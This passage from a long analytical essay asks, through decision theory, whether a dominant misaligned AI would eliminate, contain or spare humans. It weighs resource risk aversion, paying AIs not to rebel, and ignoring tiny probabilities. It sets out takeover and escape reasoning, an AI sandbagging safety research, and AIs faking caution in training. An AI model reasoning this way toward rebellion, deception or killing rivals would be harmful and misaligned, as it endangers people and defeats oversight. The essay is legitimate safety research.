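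Even an AI that genuinely cares about people might not care enough to spare them, depending on how it measures that concern. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion, so a billionth of the AI's resources is about four galaxies. An AI that sets aside a small share of its wealth for minor causes might readily give up those four galaxies, but one that assigns a fixed value to people's lives might not.

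A commenter on Redwood Research's notes gave an example of an AI that puts a fixed value on each human life. Suppose the AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand units from each star it uses. Eight billion people are then worth eight million stars to it. The AI would leave the solar system alone, but eight million stars are only slightly more than a trillionth of the 6 × 10^18 reachable stars in Bostrom's lower estimate. It would therefore give up a trillionth of those stars to spare people, but would kill them if sparing them meant losing a billionth.

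Greenblatt meant the other kind of concern, where the AI is willing to give up a small share however much it could do with it. He remarked that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That shows humans can have such motives, but an AI that cares only about how matter across the universe is finally arranged wouldn't have them.

Small preferences can also work against people. When the other considerations amount to only a billionth of what is at stake, a slight dislike of humans can decide the outcome as easily as a slight fondness. Christiano suggested that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might just not like humans very much.

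### Trade and caution

An AI with no concern for people might still let them live in exchange for a reward from someone else. The reward could come from aliens that the AI meets later. It could also come from distant agents that the AI never meets, if it believes that they will reward AIs that behave as they would like, an idea known as *acausal trade*. Christiano described how humans who had kept control of their future might offer such a reward. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and give resources to those that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

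The reader who described the star-counting AI gave only a 5–10% chance that the prospect of meeting or trading with aliens would make an AI care about keeping people. For that to happen, the aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans specifically, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Soares found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he still counted that as killing the people. For an AI worried about rivals, stored brain scans are safer than living people because they can't build anything. Trade therefore gives the AI a reason to let people live only if the buyers insist on it.

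The participant who proposed the guards also mentioned uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. An AI that had beaten everyone on Earth might still meet something stronger. If it saw a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that a stronger power would destroy it for exterminating its makers, that risk would be ten times the risk of letting people live under guard, on Christiano's figures. But a stronger power might approve of an AI that dealt firmly with its rivals, or might not care at all. The AI could study people for centuries to improve its estimate of the danger they posed, but it would have almost no evidence about the preferences of a power it had never met.

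## The case for training AIs to be risk-averse in resources

The arguments for elimination and for containment start from a given attitude to risk in the AI, but other writers think developers could shape that attitude before any AI becomes dominant. If developers made an AI too cautious to gamble on a takeover, the question of how it would treat people afterwards would not arise.

### Early versions of the argument

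In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would want to protect themselves and acquire resources. Carl Shulman argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that this is less alarming when an AI could plausibly beat humanity but isn't confident of doing so, because a lower chance of winning gives it less reason to attack. If people couldn't build reliably safe AIs, they might still build ones whose demands for resources were easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to satisfying them.

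A year later, Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, claimed that all but a narrow class of utility functions would make an AI risk-averse in resources. In a talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon described a confined AI that can either try to take over the universe or cooperate for a reward. The attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding; otherwise, people catch the AI and shut it down. If the universe has a utility of 1 and shutdown has a utility of 0, the AI should cooperate whenever a guaranteed reward has a utility above 0.8. A risk-neutral AI would want more than four fifths of the universe, but an AI that soon runs out of uses for resources might settle for a tiny fraction.

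Salamon illustrated the claim with AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times more than the guaranteed trillionth. If n is larger still, the AI might stake everything on the chance, perhaps 10^−20, that some strange physics is real and would give it vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and Salamon argued that twice as much of the universe wouldn't make it twice as good at those.

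This seems a weak reason to expect most AIs to be cautious. An AI that values every star equally is like the one with the middle value of n, and such AIs may be a broad class. Even the AI that wants only a few copies might use the rest of the universe to check that it had made them, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Salamon thought the idea was worth investigating but not something to count on.

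### Paying an AI not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be cautious rather than rely on caution arising by itself. An AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended has little to lose by rebelling, because the developers will modify it or shut it down if it pursues those goals openly. Thornley and MacAskill would therefore pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money on almost anything they like, subject to safety checks.

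A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. It probably wouldn't believe an offer that large, and if people did hand over half, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

The price is very different for an AI with CARA preferences and an α of 0.01. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that rebellion wins it everything and a 50% chance that rebellion leaves it with nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects people to keep their promise to pay x dollars with a probability of 51%, and otherwise to pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

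0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, which is just over $393. Thornley and MacAskill put it at about $394, the lump-sum equivalent of ten cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (fragments of text) a second, that wage is about 0.1% of what leading companies charge for using their best models.

More generally, let p be the AI's probability that people pay it for cooperating, and q its probability that a rebellion succeeds. If victory brings practically unlimited resources, the payment has to exceed

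**x = (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).**

A deal is possible only if p is greater than q, no matter how much the developers offer. The price is then modest unless the two are extremely close. With q at 50%, the price is $179 when p is 60%, $393 when p is 51%, and still only $622 when p is 50.1%. The developers' reputation for keeping promises therefore matters more than the size of their offers.

Thornley and MacAskill still recommend paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how cautious the AI is or how much it trusts them. They add that AIs' interests might matter morally, which would be another reason to pay well. They would also pay each running copy of an AI separately, since one copy may not care whether another is paid.

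Developers could use the same method to get an AI to do good work as well as to obey. Suppose an AI is deliberately underperforming at safety research because finishing it would lower the chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do the work properly, while the risk-averse AI would do it for $1.99. If nobody can judge the work yet, developers could promise to pay once they can judge it. At a discount rate of 10%, a five-year wait raises the $394 payment to about $633.

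### How much caution to aim for

An AI can be much less risk-averse than this and still cooperate for an affordable payment. With an α of 0.000001, it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a coin flip for $2,001, so it is nearly risk-neutral about ordinary sums. But its utility still has an upper limit, and a few million dollars brings it close to that limit. In the same choice between a 50% chance of everything and a 51% chance of payment, it would cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day's work by a superintelligent AI to be worth much more than that.

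Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI with an α of 0.01 cooperates, because cooperation has an expected utility of about 0.5 and theft only about 0.09. If α were above roughly 0.07, the AI would steal the $10, because the higher chance of success would matter more to it than the extra money.

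### Would the preference survive reflection?

Thornley and MacAskill admit that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. A clever AI might come to agree and stop being cautious. They reply that CARA preferences have none of the defects that usually give an agent a reason to change its preferences. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, which protects it from *money pumps*, series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that together are certain to leave it worse off.

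Many cautious agents have a reason to accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse if they expect to face it many times. Someone who refuses a single coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 might gladly accept ten thousand of them, since the wins would almost certainly outweigh the losses, and might then decide to accept each flip as it comes. A CARA agent that refuses one flip also refuses the whole series. It ranks gambles by the average value of e^(−αx), where x is the gain or loss in dollars. Lower scores are better, and not playing scores 1. With α at 0.01, one flip scores about 1.53. The scores of independent gambles multiply, so ten thousand flips score about 1.53^10,000, and the agent dislikes the series even more than a single flip. The same arithmetic answers the worry that many copies of an AI might agree to take risks together.

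Real AIs would only approximate CARA, so they would still have some of these gaps. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent with limited computing power would have gaps of this kind whatever its preferences, so the AI couldn't close them by becoming less cautious.

An AI could also keep its values but change its beliefs about what resources can do. Wei Dai, a commenter on the proposal, imagined an AI that believes everything it cares about depends on winning one all-out war. Resources would be almost useless to it until it had enough to win, so it would take large gambles to get enough. Thornley agreed, but thought the belief unlikely. Even a fairly small chance that resources could do some good without victory would make the AI cautious again.

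### Seizing power to avoid disaster

Cautious agents care a lot about the worst outcomes, and an AI might see taking over as a way to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. They add a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips unless the AI successfully rebels. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it cuts the risk of disaster to 10%.

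If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving $394 and spending it on blue paperclips. It therefore faces a 10.2% chance of a disaster softened by 394 blue paperclips and a 9.8% chance of the full disaster. For this AI, harm grows so steeply that the softened disaster is only about a fiftieth as bad as the full one, so it very narrowly prefers to cooperate.

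The result depends on the AI being able to use its payment after a disaster. If the disaster destroyed the AI and everything it owned, the payment wouldn't reduce the loss. Thornley and MacAskill also warn that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of a hellish future. They advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within fixed rules.

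A related worry is that an AI that dislikes uncertainty might take over because people are unpredictable. The reply to this worry is stronger, because a successful takeover is already worth almost the maximum utility of 1, so making its results more predictable can add very little. In an example where victory brings only 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of human unpredictability raises the necessary payment from about 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18.

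### Would training carry over to a real chance of takeover?

Thornley and MacAskill suggest offering AIs choices between gambles with real prizes, and training them to choose as a CARA agent would. Developers could also pay AIs during ordinary training, setting each payment so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to its reward. If α is 0.01, an AI with no money would receive about $11 for a reward worth 0.1 units of utility, while an AI that already had $161 would receive about $69.

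Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from much smaller gambles. Michael Dickens, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs*, objected that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any preferences. He found it odd to expect developers to fail to stop an AI from wanting to cover the universe in paperclips but succeed in making it want to do so cautiously. On LessWrong, Greenblatt also doubted that the training would carry over to an AI with badly wrong goals, and later called this probably the most important disagreement.

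In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley replied that he wasn't confident either that caution learned in training would carry over, but he thought the chances were good enough to justify larger experiments. Small experiments had given good but imperfect results. He argued that caution is easier to train than obedience because developers can calculate the right choice in every gamble, and because an AI can have almost any goal as long as it pursues that goal cautiously. An AI might also learn caution early in training, before it understands its situation well enough to fake being cautious.

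Thornley and MacAskill propose training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. For an AI that has learned the function with α at 0.01, offering $100,000 is almost as good a test as offering the universe, because both are worth practically 1. But an AI might have learned only to give cautious answers when someone describes a gamble in dollars. It could pass the same test and still rebel, since a real chance to take over wouldn't look like a question about gambling.

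### Delay and lost warnings

The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen objected that cautious AIs might only postpone a takeover until it was more likely to succeed. Greenblatt went further and suggested that developers should perhaps want AIs to take risks, because a takeover attempt that was very unlikely to succeed could give people clear evidence of the danger. Cautious AIs might instead do nothing, or accept payments, until AIs took over.

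Thornley answered that a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that an attempt would have to get quite far before it convinced anyone. Developers could instead pay cautious AIs to reveal their goals, find security flaws and watch other AIs. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the plan would remove "warning shots". MacAskill replied that an AI that accepted payment to show it had the wrong goals would have a similar effect without the damage.

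Greenblatt thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal in a laboratory. Thornley suggested that everyone with access to an AI could give it money to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else. Greenblatt seems right about how the public would react, since an AI that misspends $100 sounds more like a faulty product than a threat. Greenblatt also worried that companies would retrain their AIs until they stopped accepting deals, which might select for worse motives. Even so, he guessed that cautious AIs would be better overall than risk-neutral ones if developers could choose.

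### Bribes and threats

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation for ten cents a day, someone else might be able to buy it too. Mallen thought that adversaries who seemed likely to win could easily manipulate risk-averse AIs. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI cares about whether an offer is credible and hardly at all about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to keep a promise, it will choose the developers' offer even if the outsider promises it the whole universe. Developers can make their offers more credible by building up a record of paying, while any offer from an outsider might be a test.

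Dai asked what would happen if a foreign power threatened to destroy the AI's data centres unless the AI helped it. Thornley thought the developers could still prevail, because they could watch the AI more closely than the foreign power could, and more credibly threaten to take away its wealth if it betrayed them. Dai replied that this makes the developers themselves a permanent danger to the AI, because they might ruin it through error, institutional decay or a change in politics. Staying exposes the AI to this danger continuously (a state risk), while trying to escape exposes it once to the risk of being caught (a step risk). Over time, the risk of staying could add up to more than the risk of being caught.

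Thornley answered that a CARA agent is in effect short-sighted, because it badly wants about $400 more than it has and cares very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day it earns $400 in 40 days, and its developers are unlikely to ruin it that quickly. This argument works well if the AI spends its wages as it goes or if its savings are safe, but less well if developers can confiscate what it has saved. With α at 0.01, losing $1,000 would lower the AI's utility about 22,000 times as much as unlimited further wealth would raise it. A rich AI would therefore care much more about protecting its savings than about earning the next $400, and Dai's comparison would apply again.

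### AIs that are almost certain to win

None of this restrains an AI that is nearly sure of success. Thornley calculated that a salary with a present value of $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of winning were above 99.97%. That assumes the AI is certain it will receive the salary. If it sees a 5% chance that people will break their promise, it will rebel whenever its chance of winning is above 95%, however much they offer. Salamon had already noted that people might go back on a deal or that society might become too unstable to honour it.

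Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, including earlier versions of the same AI during its training, and to use those AIs' work to give later, stronger AIs the right goals. Mallen thought the plan could be a good backup if AIs were likely to have the wrong goals, had less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and nobody could pause their development.

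The wage calculation also stops applying once an AI is dominant. The AI already has the resources that a rebellion would have won, and nobody can pay it or withhold its pay. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal is about whether an AI would seize power, and hardly addresses how a cautious AI would treat people who might later take that power back.

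## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

A dominant AI might leave people alone, even if it didn't care about them or expect a reward, because it ignored one-in-a-million threats. Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that a rational agent may treat very small chances as zero, however much is at stake. If they are right, the AI wouldn't have to act on every remote danger, even with trillions of stars to lose.

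### Pascal's mugging and the coin game

The view answers puzzles like the one in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance (10^−16) that the mugger can and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. That comes to 100 days on average in exchange for one, and Pascal, who values every day equally, hands over the wallet.

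People with no weapons could try the same thing on an AI that valued every star equally. If the AI had 6 × 10^18 stars to lose and saw a one in 10 quadrillion chance that someone had hidden a rival that could take them all, it should give up as many as 600 stars to remove that chance. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, so the vast stakes needn't come from magic.

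The idea of ignoring small chances is much older than the mugger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The player has a half chance of winning $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite, but Bernoulli thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins to play. His solution, quoted in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If the player ignores every outcome less likely than one in 10,000, only the first 13 count, and the game is worth about $13.

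### How small is small enough?

The one in 10,000 cutoff comes from the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. It was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher, suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the cutoff can reasonably vary from person to person.

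An AI that used Buffon's cutoff would ignore a single one-in-a-million threat, because that probability is a hundred times smaller than the cutoff. It would also ignore the threat if it used Condorcet's cutoff, but there the probability is only seven times smaller. With Monton's cutoff, the AI would act, because the probability is two billion times larger than the cutoff. It would even act on the one-in-a-billion risk that Christiano attached to people under guard.

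Buffon's reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI. Someone who faced a one in 10,000 risk of death every day would live about 27 more years on average. That might be enough for a man of 56, but not for an AI with plans for the next billion years.

### Why ignore small chances at all?

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) mainly objects that people who chase tiny chances will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for nothing. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that wins and losses average out over many gambles. Monton replies that we live only once, and not for long enough to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. That reply is less persuasive for an AI that expects to make decisions for millions of years, although an AI that lost all its power would have no later gambles to make up the loss.

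Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that agents may ignore small chances but don't have to. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, and any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. This includes the rule that agents may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, objects that a rule with a margin of error would need a further margin, and so on, until agents could ignore everything. Wilkinson also notes that Smith prefers a version in which, if the number of outcomes is finite, the margin is always smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome. That version wouldn't help much, because an AI that sees a one-in-a-million chance of losing power and otherwise expects to keep it faces only two outcomes and must count both.

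Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason: evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for very unlikely outcomes. This seems right about muggers who claim magical powers, but it is less convincing about people who might build a rival AI, since a dominant AI could count their computers and study their abilities.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

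Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid betting on tiny probabilities without giving up something else. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and with each further swap he multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

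An agent that thinks the last ticket is better than the first is *reckless*. For such an agent, a large enough prize can make any chance, however tiny, better than any sure benefit. A *timid* agent turns down one of the swaps however much the devil increases the prize. Ignoring small probabilities is a form of timidity. The only other option is to think that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Those preferences aren't *transitive*, because A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

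A dominant AI can reach only so many stars, so the devil would run out of prizes after about 20 tenfold swaps, but smaller steps still cause a problem. Suppose the AI faces the certain loss of one star, and each step makes the loss 0.2% larger and 0.1% less likely. Each step raises the average loss, so each seems to make things worse. After about 13,800 steps, the AI faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing about a trillion stars. If every step did make things worse, an AI with transitive preferences should give up one star for certain to avoid that threat.

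Suppose the AI counts chances above Buffon's cutoff in full and ignores the rest. At step 9,205, it faces a loss of about 97 million stars with a probability just above one in 10,000, and would give up about 9,700 stars to prevent it. At step 9,206, the possible loss is slightly larger, but its probability is below the cutoff, so the AI would give up nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the related objection that agents who ignore small chances can't tell a small risk from a much smaller one. Such an AI might let people's chances of building a rival grow from one in a million to almost one in 10,000 for the sake of some trivial convenience, then suddenly crack down when they passed the cutoff.

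### Wilkinson's defence of following tiny chances

Wilkinson calls recklessness *fanaticism* and thinks we should accept it. Most people find it absurd, but Wilkinson gives their reaction little weight because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

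Wilkinson's most powerful arguments concern events that the agent can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Kosonen makes a very similar argument, which is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose an AI can have one star for certain or a 24% chance of five. A region far beyond its reach will contain no usable stars if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, the region will contain one, two, three or four, each with an overall chance of 19%.

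If the AI takes the sure star, there is a 24% chance that the universe has one star in total, and a 19% chance each of two, three, four and five. If it gambles, the chance of five is 24%, and the chance of one, two, three or four is 19% each. The gamble moves five percentage points from the worst total to the best, so it must be better overall (a principle called *stochastic dominance*). The AI can't affect the distant region, so the region shouldn't change which option is better, and the gamble must also be better on its own. By the same steps, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 stars is better than one star for certain. Losses work the same way, so the AI should give up a star to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,001.

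One reply, which Kosonen takes from the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, is that nobody can always ignore distant regions. If there is a St. Petersburg game both here and far away, ignoring the distant region contradicts stochastic dominance. And if the principle of ignoring distant regions fails in that case, it is hard to see what would justify it in simpler ones. This reply weakens Wilkinson's argument, but it doesn't show that ignoring small chances is right.

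Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that fanatics would have to spend their lives chasing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Like the AI in Salamon's example, a fanatical AI might therefore care more about strange physics than about human rivals. It would still want people out of the way if they might interrupt its research.

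### A thousand small threats

Suppose a thousand research groups each have a separate one-in-a-million chance of building a rival this year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about one in a thousand. An AI with Buffon's cutoff would ignore every group if it considered them one at a time, but would act if it considered them together. Barrington argues that this is unavoidable for any agent that ignores unlikely possibilities, because its choices depend on how it divides up the world.

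*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a game that anyone would want to play. It pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some large N. If N is 20,000, a player wins almost $10,000 on average and can't lose more than a dollar. But each outcome has a probability below one in 10,000, so a player following a simple version of Buffon's rule would ignore them all.

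Defenders answer that the agent should add up small chances before deciding what to ignore. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes, and gives the example of seatbelts, where it is sensible to set a policy based on the total risk of many trips. Kosonen discusses counting outcomes of equal utility as a single outcome. All thousand groups threaten the AI with the same loss of power, so it would treat them as a single one-in-a-thousand risk.

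Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, *tail discounting*, though they don't endorse it. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the two ends, up to the cutoff probability at each end. With Buffon's cutoff, the AI would have reason to suppress about 900 of the thousand groups, if doing so took few enough resources, and to tolerate the last hundred. But other dangers also count towards the cutoff, so if the AI faced an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything for some other reason, it would have reason to suppress all thousand groups.

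Tail discounting also uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, so the AI would kill the members of the last hundred groups if doing so had no downside for it. The cutoff protects them only if the AI has some other reason to let them live, such as the effort of killing them. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that every precise version of the view, including tail discounting, leads either to conclusions as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

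### Threats that return or develop in stages

If a threat has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding each year, its cumulative probability passes Condorcet's cutoff in seven years and Buffon's in about a century. An AI that considered each year separately could ignore the threat every time and still probably lose power within a million years. Kosonen describes a similar problem, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits, even though the systems together would almost certainly have stopped it.

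Defenders can say that each operator should consider what all of them could achieve together, but then what one operator should do depends on the choices of strangers she can't influence. This is less of a problem for a single AI, which can choose one policy for its whole future. But if that future lasts a million years, Buffon's cutoff would let it ignore only yearly risks below about one in ten billion. Adding up risks makes the view more sensible but removes most of the protection it might have given people.

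Even an AI that adds up its risks can make inconsistent choices over time when a threat develops in stages. Suppose people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding enough chips to build a rival, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing it. Today the whole threat is one in a million, and an AI with Buffon's cutoff ignores it. If the AI later learns that people have hidden the chips, the remaining danger is one in a thousand, and it might take drastic action. From today's point of view, that reaction is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large loss, with no benefit likely enough to count. So the AI would give something up now to stop itself from reacting later, although it could just decide not to react.

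*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that agents who ignore small chances are vulnerable to money pumps for this kind of reason. An agent could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But the AI would then have to leave people alone even after it found the chips, and I doubt many AIs would.

### Which rule would a dominant AI follow?

Rationality alone may not settle whether an AI ignores remote threats. Agents that ignore small chances are vulnerable to money pumps, but so are fanatical agents, in choices involving St. Petersburg games. An upper limit on value has strange results too, since it can make saving a very large number of lives for certain better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. Kosonen concludes that we have to give up at least one principle of rationality that seems compelling. Two equally intelligent AIs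 might give up different principles.

The choice could then depend on how developers train the AI. Razdan proposes in *Bounding the Long Tail* that AI agents be given a cutoff so that nobody can exploit them with offers like the mugger's. A very low cutoff, perhaps close to Monton's, would be enough to prevent this, and an AI with that cutoff would still act on a one-in-a-million threat.

An AI that wasn't sure which rule was right might still end up a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility across them, any confidence in recklessness makes the agent reckless. An AI that gave fanaticism just a 1% chance of being correct would then behave like a fanatic. Other ways of handling this uncertainty avoid that result, but the AI would need a reason to prefer one of them.

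## Whether risk aversion makes a dominant AI more or less tolerant

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AIs risk-averse because a risk-averse AI would rather accept modest pay than gamble on a takeover. But such an AI could still become dominant, either by winning a conflict it was nearly certain to win or because people handed it power. It would then have a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain, so the risk aversion that kept it from rebelling might make it take extreme measures to remove a one-in-a-million threat.

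### Paying to make a loss less likely

Economists have asked whether more risk-averse people spend more on preventing losses. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to spend money on a danger. *Self-protection* makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the distinction to countries seeking security. For a dominant AI, containing possible rivals and eliminating them are both self-protection, because both lower the chance of defeat. Hiding resources where a victorious rival wouldn't find them is self-insurance.

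More risk-averse agents buy more self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984) that they don't always buy more self-protection. This is because paying for protection makes the bad outcome worse, as Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt explain in *The Value of Risk Reduction*. If burglars get in despite the alarm, the owner loses both the valuables and the price of the alarm.

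Suppose an AI has three units of resources and sees a 75% chance that a rival will take two of them. By spending one unit on defence, it can cut that chance to 25%. If it doesn't defend itself, it has a 25% chance of keeping three units and a 75% chance of keeping one. If it does, it has a 75% chance of keeping two and a 25% chance of keeping nothing. Both choices leave it with 1.5 units on average and have the same variance (a measure of spread around the average). A risk-neutral AI is indifferent between them. An AI with CARA preferences would rather not defend itself, because only defending can leave it with nothing.

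Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, discuss this pair of gambles, which a researcher named Mao presented to professional risk managers in 1970. Most of the managers also disliked the gamble with the worse possible outcome. Gollier and his co-authors compare self-protection to buying a raffle ticket. The buyer gives up a sure amount of money for a better chance of winning, so it isn't surprising that some cautious people decline.

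In 1985, Dionne and Eeckhoudt gave an example with a quadratic utility function in which risk aversion increases self-protection (effort to reduce the chance of loss) only if the chance of loss is below one half. The outcome is most uncertain when loss and safety are equally likely, so lowering the chance of loss toward one half makes the outcome less predictable, and lowering it further makes the outcome more predictable. Hofmann, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, reports similarly that when agents can also save, those with more sharply curved utility protect themselves more only if the chance of loss is small enough.

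For other utility functions, the threshold can be so far below one half that even a one-in-a-million threat exceeds it. For example, two CARA AIs might each face a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million out of a much larger fortune, which containment would cut to one in ten million. An AI with α at 0.0001 would pay up to about $23,000 for containment. An AI with α at 0.01, a hundred times more risk-averse, would pay only about $230, because it cares so much about the remaining chance of loss that it doesn't want to be even a few hundred dollars poorer if the loss happens.

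Timing can also matter. Gollier and colleagues describe a model by Menegatti in which the agent spends on protection in one period and becomes safer in the next. This spending works much like saving for hard times, and agents who tend to save more against uncertainty also spend more on protection. An AI that could use this year's surplus to make later centuries safer would be in roughly the same position.

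### When the loss is total

The ambiguity disappears if the AI would lose everything in a defeat. Spending half its resources on defence would then leave it no worse off if it lost, because the rival would have taken those resources anyway.

Let w be the AI's wealth, e the amount it spends on safety, and q(e) its chance of survival after spending that amount. If having nothing has a utility of zero, the AI's expected utility is q(e) × u(w − e). The best e satisfies

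**q′(e)/q(e) = u′(w − e)/u(w − e).**

The left side is the proportional rise in the chance of survival from spending one more dollar, and the right side is the proportional fall in utility from having one dollar less. If spending another dollar would raise the AI's chance of survival by a billionth and lower its utility by less than a billionth, the AI should spend it.

The reciprocal of the right side, u/u′, is the *fear of ruin*, which Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1977. In *Fear of Ruin* (2005), Foncel and Treich showed that an agent facing a small chance p of losing everything will pay about p × u/u′ to remove it. They also proved that an agent with more fear of ruin will pay more whatever the probability, and that agents who are more risk-averse in the usual sense have more fear of ruin. So greater risk aversion always raises what an agent will pay to remove a risk of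 total loss. The same ratio appears in a standard economic model of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, if they have no use for money after death.

For a risk-neutral agent, fear of ruin equals wealth. For a CARA agent, it is (e^(αw) − 1)/α, which grows exponentially with wealth. If α is 0.01, an AI with $100 has a fear of ruin of about $172. At $1,000 it is $2.2 million, and at $2,000 it is $48.5 billion. Foncel and Treich explain that any risk-averse agent's fear of ruin rises with wealth because a richer agent has more to lose and values each dollar less.

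This is consistent with the rule that a CARA agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth, because the rule applies to gambles with fixed stakes. An AI with an α of 0.01 would pay about $2.18 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000, whether it owned $1,000 or $1 trillion. But if the threat is losing everything, an AI that owns $1 trillion has much more to lose than one that owns $1,000.

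### How much a dominant AI would give up

The next figures come from an original calculation using the CARA function from *Risk-Averse AIs* and Foncel and Treich's definition of what an agent would pay to remove a risk. Suppose a dominant AI owns the equivalent of $1 trillion and faces a single one-in-a-million chance of losing it all. A risk-neutral AI would pay up to $1 million, a millionth of its resources, to remove the threat.

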